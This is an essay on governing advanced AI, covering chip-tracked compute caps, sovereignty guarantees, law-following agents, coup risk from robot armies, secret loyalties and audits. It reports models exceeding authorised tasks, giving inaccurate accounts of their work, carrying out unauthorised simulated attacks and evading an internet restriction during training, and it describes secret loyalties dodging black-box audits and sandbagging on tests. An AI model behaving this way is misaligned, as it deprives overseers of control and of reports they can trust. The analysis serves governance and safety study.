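The limits could serve two aims. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets one state get ahead but assures the others that it won't use its lead to threaten their independence, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

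Aarne and Petrie list several ways to preserve the balance. States could cap the computing power used to train each model, or the total in their data centres. A leader could share its best model by installing it on flexHEG devices in another country, which could then use it privately and permanently but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Or each bloc could hold a veto over the others' largest training runs. They compare this veto to the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but without physical attacks. They don't expect states to use it often, but it would give a lagging state some leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

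The leading state would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. But such a guarantee is difficult to design because nobody can list the dangerous technologies in advance. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. A treaty could ban known threats to submarines, but a ban on unknown ones would require monitoring a rival's whole research system. By the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the weaker state would have lost most of its bargaining power.

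The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how much a sovereignty guarantee must be worth. With a large shift in power, the declining side got 1.42 from attacking. If it keeps the whole prize in the first period, worth 1, the guarantee must be worth at least 0.42/0.9, or about 0.47, in the second. A government that mainly wants to survive might value secure independence that highly, even if its rival became far richer. One that wants regional influence probably would not, and would hold out for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still had leverage.

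### A cap on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power used in training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B agree that no training run will use more than 10^26 operations. Each country has a million registered flexHEG chips, and each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. The chips report daily but don't block anything.

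Every day B sees how many of A's chips have reported, roughly where they are, and a signed statement that no run on them has passed the cap. It doesn't see what A is training. An international inspectorate could see more under *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which calls for a halt to superintelligence. The inspectorate could monitor declared runs, ask for saved copies of the model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It would keep what it learned secret unless it found a violation.

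If A lets a run on its registered chips exceed the cap, the guarantee processors can no longer sign the daily statement, so B knows within a day.

A more cunning government would hide chips and claim they were lost. Suppose that 200,000 of A's chips stop reporting and A says that a fire destroyed them. B knows at once that they are missing, but not why. If A can defeat the enclosures immediately, a run on the missing chips can reach the cap in about six days and ten times the cap in 58. With 20,000 chips, the same runs would take 58 days and 579 days, so B can be more patient about small losses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could also need a renewable licence, which the parties would not renew for any that went missing. This would help if A had really lost the chips or could not break into them.

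Suppose B spends ten days demanding explanations and then concludes that A is cheating. B has 48 days left before A reaches ten times the cap. It can threaten sanctions, offer talks or start a run of the same size, which would finish ten days after A's. A's lead therefore equals the time B took to decide. If the agreement had used blocking chips, B would also have to unblock its own, and if that took another 60 days, A's lead would be 70 days. If capability doubles every three weeks, as in an earlier example, a ten-day lead makes A's AI about 1.4 times as capable as B's, and a 70-day lead makes it about ten times as capable.

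This is why Aarne and Petrie think an agreement limited to reporting would probably be more stable, even though it is easier to leave. They make an exception if breaking the rules for a few hours could win decisive power, but they don't find that plausible at present.

The hardest breach to find would involve chips that A never registered. B would see no reports stop, so it would have to rely on spies, satellite images and records of who bought chipmaking equipment. The supply chain would help somewhat, since no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone. If B found a secret site with 20,000 chips after 200 days, the site would have passed the cap long before but would be only about a third of the way to ten times the cap.

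A will also ask whether cheating is worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie give the present balance a value of 1. Let W be the value of winning an unrestricted race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the chance that the first to break the agreement goes on to win. Losing the race is worth nothing. The agreement is stable if

W(1 − d)w < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, w must be below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep it there. But if W is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so a small advantage from cheating would be enough to make it worthwhile. A government that also saw no danger of catastrophe (d = 0) would cheat whenever it expected a better than even chance of winning.

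The same inequality shows why a state with a large lead may never sign. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, which is more than the agreement offers. Rivals can therefore agree on caps more easily while they are closely matched, or while nobody knows who is ahead.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. If developers could get the same result with half the computing power each year, then after three years a training run at the cap could match one that originally needed eight times as much. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but if each change needed unanimous approval, any one of them could block it. They could cap the abilities of models instead, although developers can train a model to do badly on tests. The *International Agreement* would also restrict dangerous research. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds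 It, would have verifiers report on research to an executive council while keeping as many secrets as possible. However, research is much harder to monitor than chips because a new idea doesn't need large amounts of electricity. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

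Secrecy is a less serious obstacle for a cap, because B needs only a yes-or-no answer. Some questions, such as whether a biology model could design weapons, require more context. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, suggests that a secure AI system could read both parties' confidential information and report only its conclusion. The parties would still have to agree that the system was honest and that nobody could access what it had read.

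### How a leading state could reassure the others

A leader that won't accept a cap may still want to persuade its rivals not to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They call such a threat "trampling".

Governments often show that they mean what they say by making a sacrifice up front, but this works poorly here. A leading country that planned to dominate its rivals would make the sacrifice as readily as a peaceful one, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong. A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle, but it has to exceed the gains from domination. Damage to America's reputation would hardly be enough, because a country that no longer needed partners would care less about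 what they thought. And even if every official in Washington is sincere today, their successors may not be, and power may change the officials themselves.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weak measures. AI developers write model specifications, which set out how their systems should behave. These could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. The government could publish its procedures for changing that part of a specification and limit access to models that lack it. It could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and stop limiting briefings on the most secret weapons programmes to a handful of members of Congress when AI helped to create the weapons.

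Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition, since it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Any of these reforms could also alarm rivals by suggesting that powerful new weapons were on the way.

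None of this would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would dominate it. But rivals would probably be unsure whether the United States could gain the power to do so and how it would use that power. In the bargaining model, a declining side that was uncertain attacked only if it thought the chance of the larger shift in power was above 44 percent. A few measures that lowered its estimate from 50 to 40 percent would prevent the war, even if they couldn't prove that the larger shift wouldn't happen.

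For more dangerous situations, Patell and Guest describe three mechanisms that they consider speculative. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money would be a poor choice, because a fortune today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Chips might be better: the United States could place many of them in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

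Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Because they have to detect the attack first, their owner could fake one to unlock them, and an enemy could disguise a real one to keep them locked. A missile that stops working outside a fixed area would be easier to make, because it only has to detect its own location. In either case, the restricted weapons would need to make up much of the arsenal, and rivals would have to confirm that the owner had no secret replacements without the locks.

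Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder version, in which UN sanctions returned if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm under automatic degradation could leave a country defenceless, which is worse than the serious economic harm that mistaken sanctions can do. An enemy might fake evidence of a first strike to bring this about. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept mechanisms like these today, and they are not sure that it should.

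### Defences that both sides can check

The engineer Eric Drexler is much more hopeful. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he writes that advanced AI will let countries design and build complex systems so quickly that they can deploy defences on an unprecedented scale. He thinks rivals could compete much as they do now and then switch to defence late in the race, once the risks had frightened them enough. Officials would need to prepare the plans in advance, but nobody would have to adopt them until then.

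Drexler's argument applies even if defence costs more than attack. Suppose it takes three interceptors to stop one attacking drone. Attack has the advantage in an even contest, but a country with ten interceptors for every drone its rival owns is still safe. Verification is essential, because the rival could otherwise build more drones in secret. Drexler calls his approach to verification "structured transparency", and his *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists some of its tools. An AI system could blank out irrelevant details in what inspectors receive, limit how many questions they ask and when, and release certain facts only if several parties agree.

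In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses a simple table of payoffs. If both sides settle for defence, each gets 95. If one successfully pursues domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both pursue domination, each may get anything between −100 and 100. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose defence. Without that confidence, the choice is unstable because each side could gain 5 by pursuing domination instead.

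The defences have to remove this temptation. If success is worth 100 and a failed bid for domination leads to an arms race worth 0 on average, a bid with probability of success q is worth 100q, which beats 95 only if q is above 95 percent. So the defences needn't be perfect if the numbers are anything like these. Drexler concedes that the numbers may leave out the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land, and a leader who valued either highly would accept worse odds.

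This plan is in tension with a sovereignty guarantee. Aarne and Petrie give advanced missile defence as an example of a technology that states might ban to protect nuclear deterrents, whereas Drexler wants both sides to build strong defences. If both sides finished at the same moment, neither could threaten the other, but if one finished first, it could attack and stop the retaliation. Drexler proposes that they coordinate the deployment in small steps and verify each one, but they would have to agree on what counts as a defence. An interceptor drone can carry a bomb, and a strike on an enemy's missile base can look defensive to the country that orders it.

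Drexler's case for feasibility is also very general. He calls it a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." This claim leaves open who would position them in time and what would happen if the attacker had equally good AI. One of his examples is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics. He admits that power on that scale immediately suggests a dystopia, but says that societies will need advanced AI to govern transparency and the exercise of power anyway.

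### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Chips can count operations, but that isn't enough to verify the many promises between states that depend on what an action means. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their users' instructions except where this would breach a treaty that states have designated. Such an agent would refuse a general's request to plan an attack that the treaty prohibited. If rivals could inspect the agents before either side deployed them, each might trust the other's agents to comply with the treaty more than it trusted the other's generals to do so.

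The inspection would have to establish three things. First, the model must be disposed to keep the treaty, even when someone tries hard to talk it out of doing so. No method can yet establish this for an advanced AI system, and Patell and Guest note that users often get models to do what their developers tried to prevent. Second, the copy in use must match the one the parties inspected, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply train away its refusals. A flexHEG could help by identifying the model on each chip. Third, there must be no other powerful model hidden elsewhere, and checking this would also require tracking chips.

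AI systems also help build their successors. A model that complied with the treaty could still help develop one that didn't, unless it was also built to work only on successors with the same commitment. Nobody knows how to make a disposition last through many generations of models.

Even an unreliable treaty-following system might help. A government that wanted to cheat would have to retrain or replace it, which would take time and involve people who might talk. But every copy would share any flaw, so it is safer to use the system alongside chip tracking and ordinary inspectors than to rely on it alone.

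### The danger of enforcing bad rules

Any of these systems could make a mistake permanent if it worked well enough. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for preserving respect for sovereignty through every future generation of AI would preserve badly chosen or malicious principles equally well. It would also make AI systems harder to correct after an accident. Respect for sovereignty is itself a debatable choice, because an AI system that never helped to undermine a foreign government would protect dictatorships as much as democracies.

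Aarne and Petrie offer several safeguards against bad rules on chips. Updates that expire need renewed consent every few months. A baseline ruleset, which they liken to a bill of rights, could always permit small-scale computing, whatever the approvers decided. A ratchet could let rules loosen but never tighten, which would be a problem if researchers discovered a new danger. Rules about future rules would also be useful, but "no unfair rules" is hard to express in a form that a chip can check. Agreements that rely only on reporting have an advantage here, because a state that finds a rule intolerable can openly break it and face the consequences.

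Ordinary people would have much less control than states, because only governments would hold the keys needed to approve licences. If a chip needs a licence from its own government to keep working, that government can switch off a newspaper's or an opposition party's AI. Aarne and Petrie would leave personal devices out of the system and accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of those states would have to agree before someone's chips could be disabled. That would help a dissident whose government had enemies among those states, but not a group that all of them disliked. For most people, the rules within their own country would matter more.

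### What exists in late 2026

Some components are already in use. Chipmakers sell confidential computing, which encrypts data inside a chip and can verify some facts about what the chip is running. When Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025, the versions for AI chips did not cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had suggested that its next generation would. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan have produced security components that a guarantee processor could use. The United States monitors and restricts chip exports. AI developers publish model specifications. Nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, though these restrain individuals and not the state that owns the weapons.

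The complete flexHEG is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. The enclosure is especially difficult because it has to withstand a government that physically holds the device, and engineers can't prove a physical barrier secure the way they can sometimes prove software correct. In February 2026 Patell and Guest repeated an estimate that the technology might take several more years. Treaty-following agents, active shields for whole arsenals and Drexler's verified defences are further off.

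States that wanted a limit sooner would have to use cruder methods, such as capping the total computing power in their data centres. This would require a register of chips and on-site inspectors, but no new hardware. Such a cap would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI, so governments would find it harder to accept than a limit on a few large training runs.

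## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and shared control inside states and companies

Treaties between states leave each government free to use robot soldiers against its own people. One protection against such use of force has been that human soldiers might refuse, and the most direct replacement would be AI systems that also refuse. But copies of one model all respond alike. In the earlier calculation, fifty people who each comply 90 percent of the time and decide independently would all carry out an unlawful order about 0.5 percent of the time, while fifty copies of a model with the same compliance rate would all carry it out 90 percent of the time. To replace the soldiers, a model would have to refuse far more reliably than any one soldier, or several models would have to differ enough that they don't all fail together.

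### The case for AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in government should be loyal to their users only within the law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

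They argue that the law restrains governments today largely through individual officials, who can go to prison or lose a lawsuit over what they do at work. An AI agent has no liberty or savings to lose. The official directing it may also be hard to punish, because immunity protects many officials and a president can pardon others. If the threat of punishment deters neither of them, the remaining option is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders.

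The problem extends beyond coups. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden and will probably receive money, since American states usually pay such damages for their employees. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would get nothing. The civil rights statute applies only to a "person", which the agent is not. The state has immunity, and the medical staff are not at fault because the agent deceived them.

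Developers could train agents to follow moral principles instead of laws. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to prefer the law. Legislatures have democratic authority to make it, most of it is in a few well-known written sources, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. AI systems also understand it fairly well. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. This is only partly encouraging, because an AI system helping someone break the law would also need to know the law to avoid getting caught.

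O'Keefe and colleagues would make the idea enforceable by imposing legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them all the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation. Governments could then bar agents from sensitive posts unless tests showed that they follow the law, much as a criminal record can keep a person out of the army. Courts could also set aside official directives from AI henchmen.

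Someone would still have to choose which laws the agents must follow, and how strictly. It matters more that an agent refuses to help with murder than that it refuses to jaywalk, and people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. The law also permits some dangerous things. Forethought points out that giving an AI system a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself, so developers need a separate rule against it. In a country where the ruler can change the law at will, law-following agents would obey any order the ruler had made legal.

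### When a president and a court disagree

Suppose a president orders AI-controlled robots to close the legislature, and government lawyers certify that emergency powers allow it. A court then rules that they don't. Should the robots follow the lawyers' reading of the law or the court's?

An American president, usually acting through the Department of Justice, can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute could require the government's AI agents to reject such an interpretation. If the agents always accept it, they will restrain everyone else in the government but not the president, who is best placed to stage a coup.

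Following the court is also risky, because a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country at once. A judge's mistake would do much more damage than it does today, and people would have more reason to put pressure on judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to three district judges chosen at random from around the country. If one judge in ten would approve the president's order, a majority of a random panel would approve it only 2.8 percent of the time. Random selection is especially important because a president who could choose the court would choose a friendly judge.

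Robots may also have to act before a court has ruled. They could predict what a court would decide, which would tie their behaviour to a human authority. The prediction would have to ignore the chance that someone bribes the judge or that the president pardons everyone involved. But courts are unlikely ever to rule on many of the rules that bind a president, so there may be nothing to predict. The robots could instead rely on their own reading of the law, but that reading might be eccentric, and every copy of the AI would act on it.

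Doing nothing until a court rules favours whichever side already holds what is in dispute, so it is not always a safe default. It would have worked in Seoul, where slow soldiers gave the Assembly time to vote. It would work badly if a president lost an election and refused to step down, because guards who did nothing would let the president stay in the palace.

A narrower rule would require less legal judgement. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an armed uprising. Everyone could recognize a breach. Clear constitutional limits help citizens resist together for the same reason. But the country would have to keep a substantial human army, and robots could still surround a parliament without firing.

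### How well models keep to their limits

AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but the agents may not comply. In 2025 Forethought judged that existing guardrails would be too easy to get around. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

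Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying within a permitted scope against pushing through obstacles. This is a problem for law-following AI because legal limits are also obstacles to finishing a task. Armies and ministries will want persistent agents, and training for persistence may make an agent less likely to stop when it should. An agent that misreports its actions also makes oversight harder, so its overseers need a separate record of what it did.

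Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports two other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. The South Korean Assembly took about that long to vote down martial law, so a similar delay in stopping robots could determine whether a coup succeeds.

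None of these tests measured how often a model would help a president break the law, so they don't provide a compliance rate for the refusal calculation. But they make it unsafe to assume that more capable models will be better at staying within their limits. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld it from the public, but the company made that decision itself. It still has the model and plans to keep refining it.

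Even a model that rarely complies with unlawful orders may eventually do so if someone can keep asking. Suppose it complies 10 percent of the time, and each new wording has an independent chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 65 percent. A human officer would remember the earlier requests and might warn somebody. Forethought recommends that developers keep and review records of use, and that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. If the first refusal sets off an alarm that prevents further requests, the chance of success stays at 10 percent.

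### What several suppliers would add

An army could also buy its AI systems from several companies, so that a fault or secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the rest. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of a robot army, and their systems respond to an unlawful order independently. If a coup needs all five systems and each has a 90 percent chance of complying, the coup has a 59 percent chance of success. That is much lower than the 90 percent chance with a single supplier, but still far above the 20 percent at which a grab becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. Getting below 20 percent would take 16 companies, as it did with human helpers, and there may never be that many able to build such systems.

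A lower compliance rate makes more difference. The table also covers the case where any three of the five systems are enough for the coup.

| Chance that each system complies | One system throughout | Five systems, all needed | Five systems, any three enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.2% | 16% |

If a coup needs all five of an army's AI systems to obey, it is not worth attempting when each system's compliance rate is below about 72 percent. With one system, the rate has to be below 20 percent. But if three of the five are enough, having five suppliers makes a coup more likely to succeed than having one whenever each system complies more often than not. At a 90 percent compliance rate, at least three will almost certainly obey. An army that buys from several suppliers therefore also has to divide its forces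 so that no small group of systems can take power.

Even a small force that complies with an unlawful order can be enough to carry it out if the systems that refuse stay out of the fight. The systems that refuse could be allowed to fight the ones that comply, but then a misunderstanding between two suppliers' robots could start a civil war.

The case for several suppliers is stronger against secret loyalties. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of having been corrupted by the same plotter. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10 percent chance of controlling the whole army. With five independent suppliers, the plotter has only a 0.9 percent chance of controlling at least three of them. Forethought warns that this protection disappears if all five companies use AI from one project to design their robots, because that project could corrupt every design. It therefore wants several AI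 projects as well as several manufacturers.

Shared training data makes AI systems less independent of one another, even without any coordination. If five developers train their models on much the same books and websites, the models may learn the same mistaken view of what a president can order. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a study of how people and language models judge whether someone took reasonable care. Human jurors and language models both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, though most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Other studies found that models sometimes differed from people and from one another, so different companies' systems need not all behave the same way.

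A small amount of overlap can do a lot of damage. Take five systems that each comply 70 percent of the time, all of which a coup needs. If they are independent, it succeeds 17 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the order touches something they all learned from the same data, so that they respond as one. The coup's chance becomes

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7^5 ≈ 22 percent

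This is above the 20 percent limit. Buyers would need to test the systems together on the same unlawful orders. If they tested each system separately and found that each complied 70 percent of the time, they still would not know whether the systems complied with the same orders.

### Sharing control over the systems

A soldier who refuses an unlawful order does so because of conscience or fear, but an AI system refuses because of its training, so anyone who can secretly retrain the system can remove this check. Most of Forethought's remedies are meant to prevent any single person from doing that.

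Developers would start by publishing model specifications that require their systems to refuse to help anyone bypass the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. Outsiders can then compare a system's behaviour with the published rules. Because AI systems will help build later generations, the rule against helping with secret loyalties protects those generations too.

Security measures then have to apply to the company's own executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use a version without guardrails unless the use was logged or other people gave permission. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several safe places. If someone later changed the model, its new fingerprint wouldn't match the stored one.

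A matching fingerprint proves only that a model has not changed since it was finished. Auditors have to look for hidden objectives to find a loyalty that was already there. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits without access to a model's internals missed secret loyalties in small open models when the auditors did not know whom the model served, and seldom found them when the auditors did know. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, training data, training code and history of changes.

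Auditors may still be at a disadvantage if the company has much better AI than they do. They could borrow the company's AI, but it might share the loyalty they are trying to detect. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the best AI research tools and having several groups test each model. Its main worry about merging all advanced AI development into one national project is that nobody outside the project might understand its systems well enough to audit them, and there would be no rival systems of similar ability to monitor them.

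AI that can find weaknesses in software would go first to the people who protect important systems, under close monitoring. Several government bodies would oversee AI for weapons research. All the main parties would have access to AI advice on political strategy, even if it was too dangerous to release to the public. If a president got excellent advice on how to weaken a court, the opposition could get equally good advice on how to defend it.

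These arrangements bring human refusal back at an earlier stage. Suppose that nobody can change a military model without approval from ten people, and that each would approve an unlawful change with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the change gets through 35 percent of the time. With five independent people who would each approve it half the time, it gets through only 3 percent of the time. Ten engineers who all depend on one chief executive may behave more like a single person. Spreading the approvals among a company's staff, outside auditors, legislators and courts is therefore better than adding more people from the same office.

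Forethought suggests two ways to apply the same idea to military command. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, so that a general would have to go through many people to use a large force. Or a large force could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger decisions would need more approvals, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful ones. Either arrangement makes an army slower, which commanders will resist if they expect to fight a faster enemy. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement and that foreign enemies can't use.

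### What outside auditors can reach

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

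Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including, according to Wilson Sonsini, unredacted versions of documents the public sees only in part. The public gets a high-level summary of the result.

These powers are useful, but the audit only checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage severe risks (DLA Piper, 2026). This is different from searching a model for a hidden loyalty, and an auditor could complete the audit without finding one. The law also regulates developers, so it doesn't govern how a president or general uses a model after the government has bought it.

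The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law. A bad audit could still harm a company more than the fine if its findings frightened customers or alerted Congress.

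The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful against a plot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting process inside each large developer, with regular summaries for its officers and directors. This process helps little if the officers are the plotters, but employees can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. Both channels work only if the company still has human employees who know what is happening.

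When Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required independent audits. Under California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to it. This could make it harder for a developer to rely on a friendly or careless auditor, but a register alone does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

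A leader powerful enough to misuse AI may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards against misuse. A president could demand AI systems without legal limits, and a chief executive could dismiss the security team. Forethought accepts that leaders could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to expect those safeguards to help anyway.

Some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. If a contract requires military AI to refuse unlawful orders, the government can't rewrite the contract alone. Legislators who receive regular reports on AI capabilities, or whose approval a project needs, will also resist losing that influence. But these protections depend on the other party's willingness to resist. A government can threaten a supplier or look for a more obedient one, and a supplier that depends on government contracts may give in.

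A leader can remove other safeguards, but removing them openly warns people. Suppose a coup would succeed 30 percent of the time if nobody expected it. If openly removing safeguards gave opponents a 40 percent chance of stopping the coup in time, its chance of success would fall to 18 percent, just below the limit. Forethought adds that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that costs little and whose purpose people already understand. This is a practical reason to make security measures convenient for engineers, since a leader could plausibly call slow and irritating ones a waste of money.

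Removing safeguards is a weaker warning sign during a war, when a leader can believably claim to need speed, or when the leader removes them one at a time. Opponents need to agree beforehand on which removals should alarm them. A published rule that no one person may command more than a certain share of the robot army would be easier to defend than a general promise of responsible use.

Many leaders may also be opportunists. Forethought thinks some would never plan a coup but might attempt one if they happened to have an obedient army and no one could stop them. Safeguards that a determined plotter could eventually remove may still keep such a leader from ever having the opportunity.

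Forethought argues that even powerful people have reason to support these protections while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. This argument will persuade a party that expects to lose some elections more than it will persuade a president who already controls the systems. A legislature therefore has its best chance of getting everyone to agree while nobody can predict who will win the next election, and before the winner would inherit a robot army.

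## Spreading capability and keeping ordinary people's leverage

An AI system that refuses an unlawful order protects people but doesn't give them bargaining power. Workers and taxpayers have leverage today because governments and companies need their labor and taxes, which they can withhold. If AI takes over their work, they will need something else valuable that they can withhold. Some proposals would spread AI technology more widely, and others would give every citizen a share of the capital or computing power behind it.

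### Forced diffusion

Buterin thinks the largest organisations are increasing their lead over the rest partly because control over technology no longer spreads as it once did. He proposes using laws and tools that get around companies' restrictions to spread that control, an approach the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog calls "forced diffusion".

Required standards make it harder for a leading company to keep its customers. The European Union requires devices to use the USB-C charging port, so a manufacturer can't lock people in with its own plug. A similar rule for AI might let customers move their records and settings to a competing service. The leading company would then earn less from people who stay only because switching is a nuisance, and have less to spend on its next model.

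Other measures on Buterin's list help those who are behind catch up. Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their skills to a rival. Copyleft licences let anyone use a piece of software if they release whatever they build from it on the same terms. China has made foreign companies share technology. Some of these measures would do little against an AI company. It can avoid copyleft by writing its own code, and employees who change jobs spread know-how only while humans do the research.

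Buterin also suggests a tax on closed technology, modelled on the European Union's carbon charge on imports. The tax would apply to both domestic and foreign products, at a rate that depended on how closed they were, and a company that shared its technology would pay nothing. A company could either pay the tax and grow more slowly, or publish its work and help its rivals.

In the earlier growth model, a leader that started at 2 and grew at x² was six times as capable as its follower by t = 0.4. A tax that removed a fifth of the leader's growth would reduce that ratio to 3.3, but the tax would have to remove half to stop the ratio from rising at all. Few governments would slow their best AI company that much during an international race, so the tax would be more useful as an incentive to publish. Publishing once wouldn't be enough, because in the model, copying held the lead down permanently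 only when the copying sped up as the leader became more capable.

A related idea is to tax intellectual property at a value its owner sets. Usually, the owner must also sell to anyone who offers that price. A company that held a patent just to block rivals would have to set a high price and pay more tax, or set a low one and risk losing the patent. With AI, though, the buyer might be an even larger company, which would leave the technology more concentrated.

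The last approach, "adversarial interoperability", needs no new tax. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term for products that work with another company's product without its permission, such as cheap ink cartridges for an expensive printer. Buterin's examples include alternative apps for social networks, which would let people keep in touch with their friends but choose their own filters. He thinks internet companies make much of their money by controlling what users see, so such an app could reduce their profits. It would do less to reduce a company's lead in AI, because the model would stay on the company's computers. The website Sci-Hub spreads the valuable thing itself, by giving away research papers without the publishers' permission. The equivalent in AI would be a leaked model.

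Forced diffusion would mostly help competitors. Ordinary people would gain a choice of suppliers, so no single company could cut them off from AI. But several AI companies may need ordinary people's work as little as one company would, and customers have leverage only while they have money to spend.

### Putting AI to work for individuals

Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible, and to make sure they own part of the AI economy by the time they stop being useful. Developers would concentrate on tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that do the whole job. This would give voters time to respond and let more people build businesses, skills and savings.

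It may not give them very long. In April 2025 Drago and Laine expected the period to last at least a few years. They cited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. On that trend, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time. Drago and Laine thought better algorithms would very likely bring that date forward, but that it would take longer for AI to become able to do vaguer work, which depends on context.

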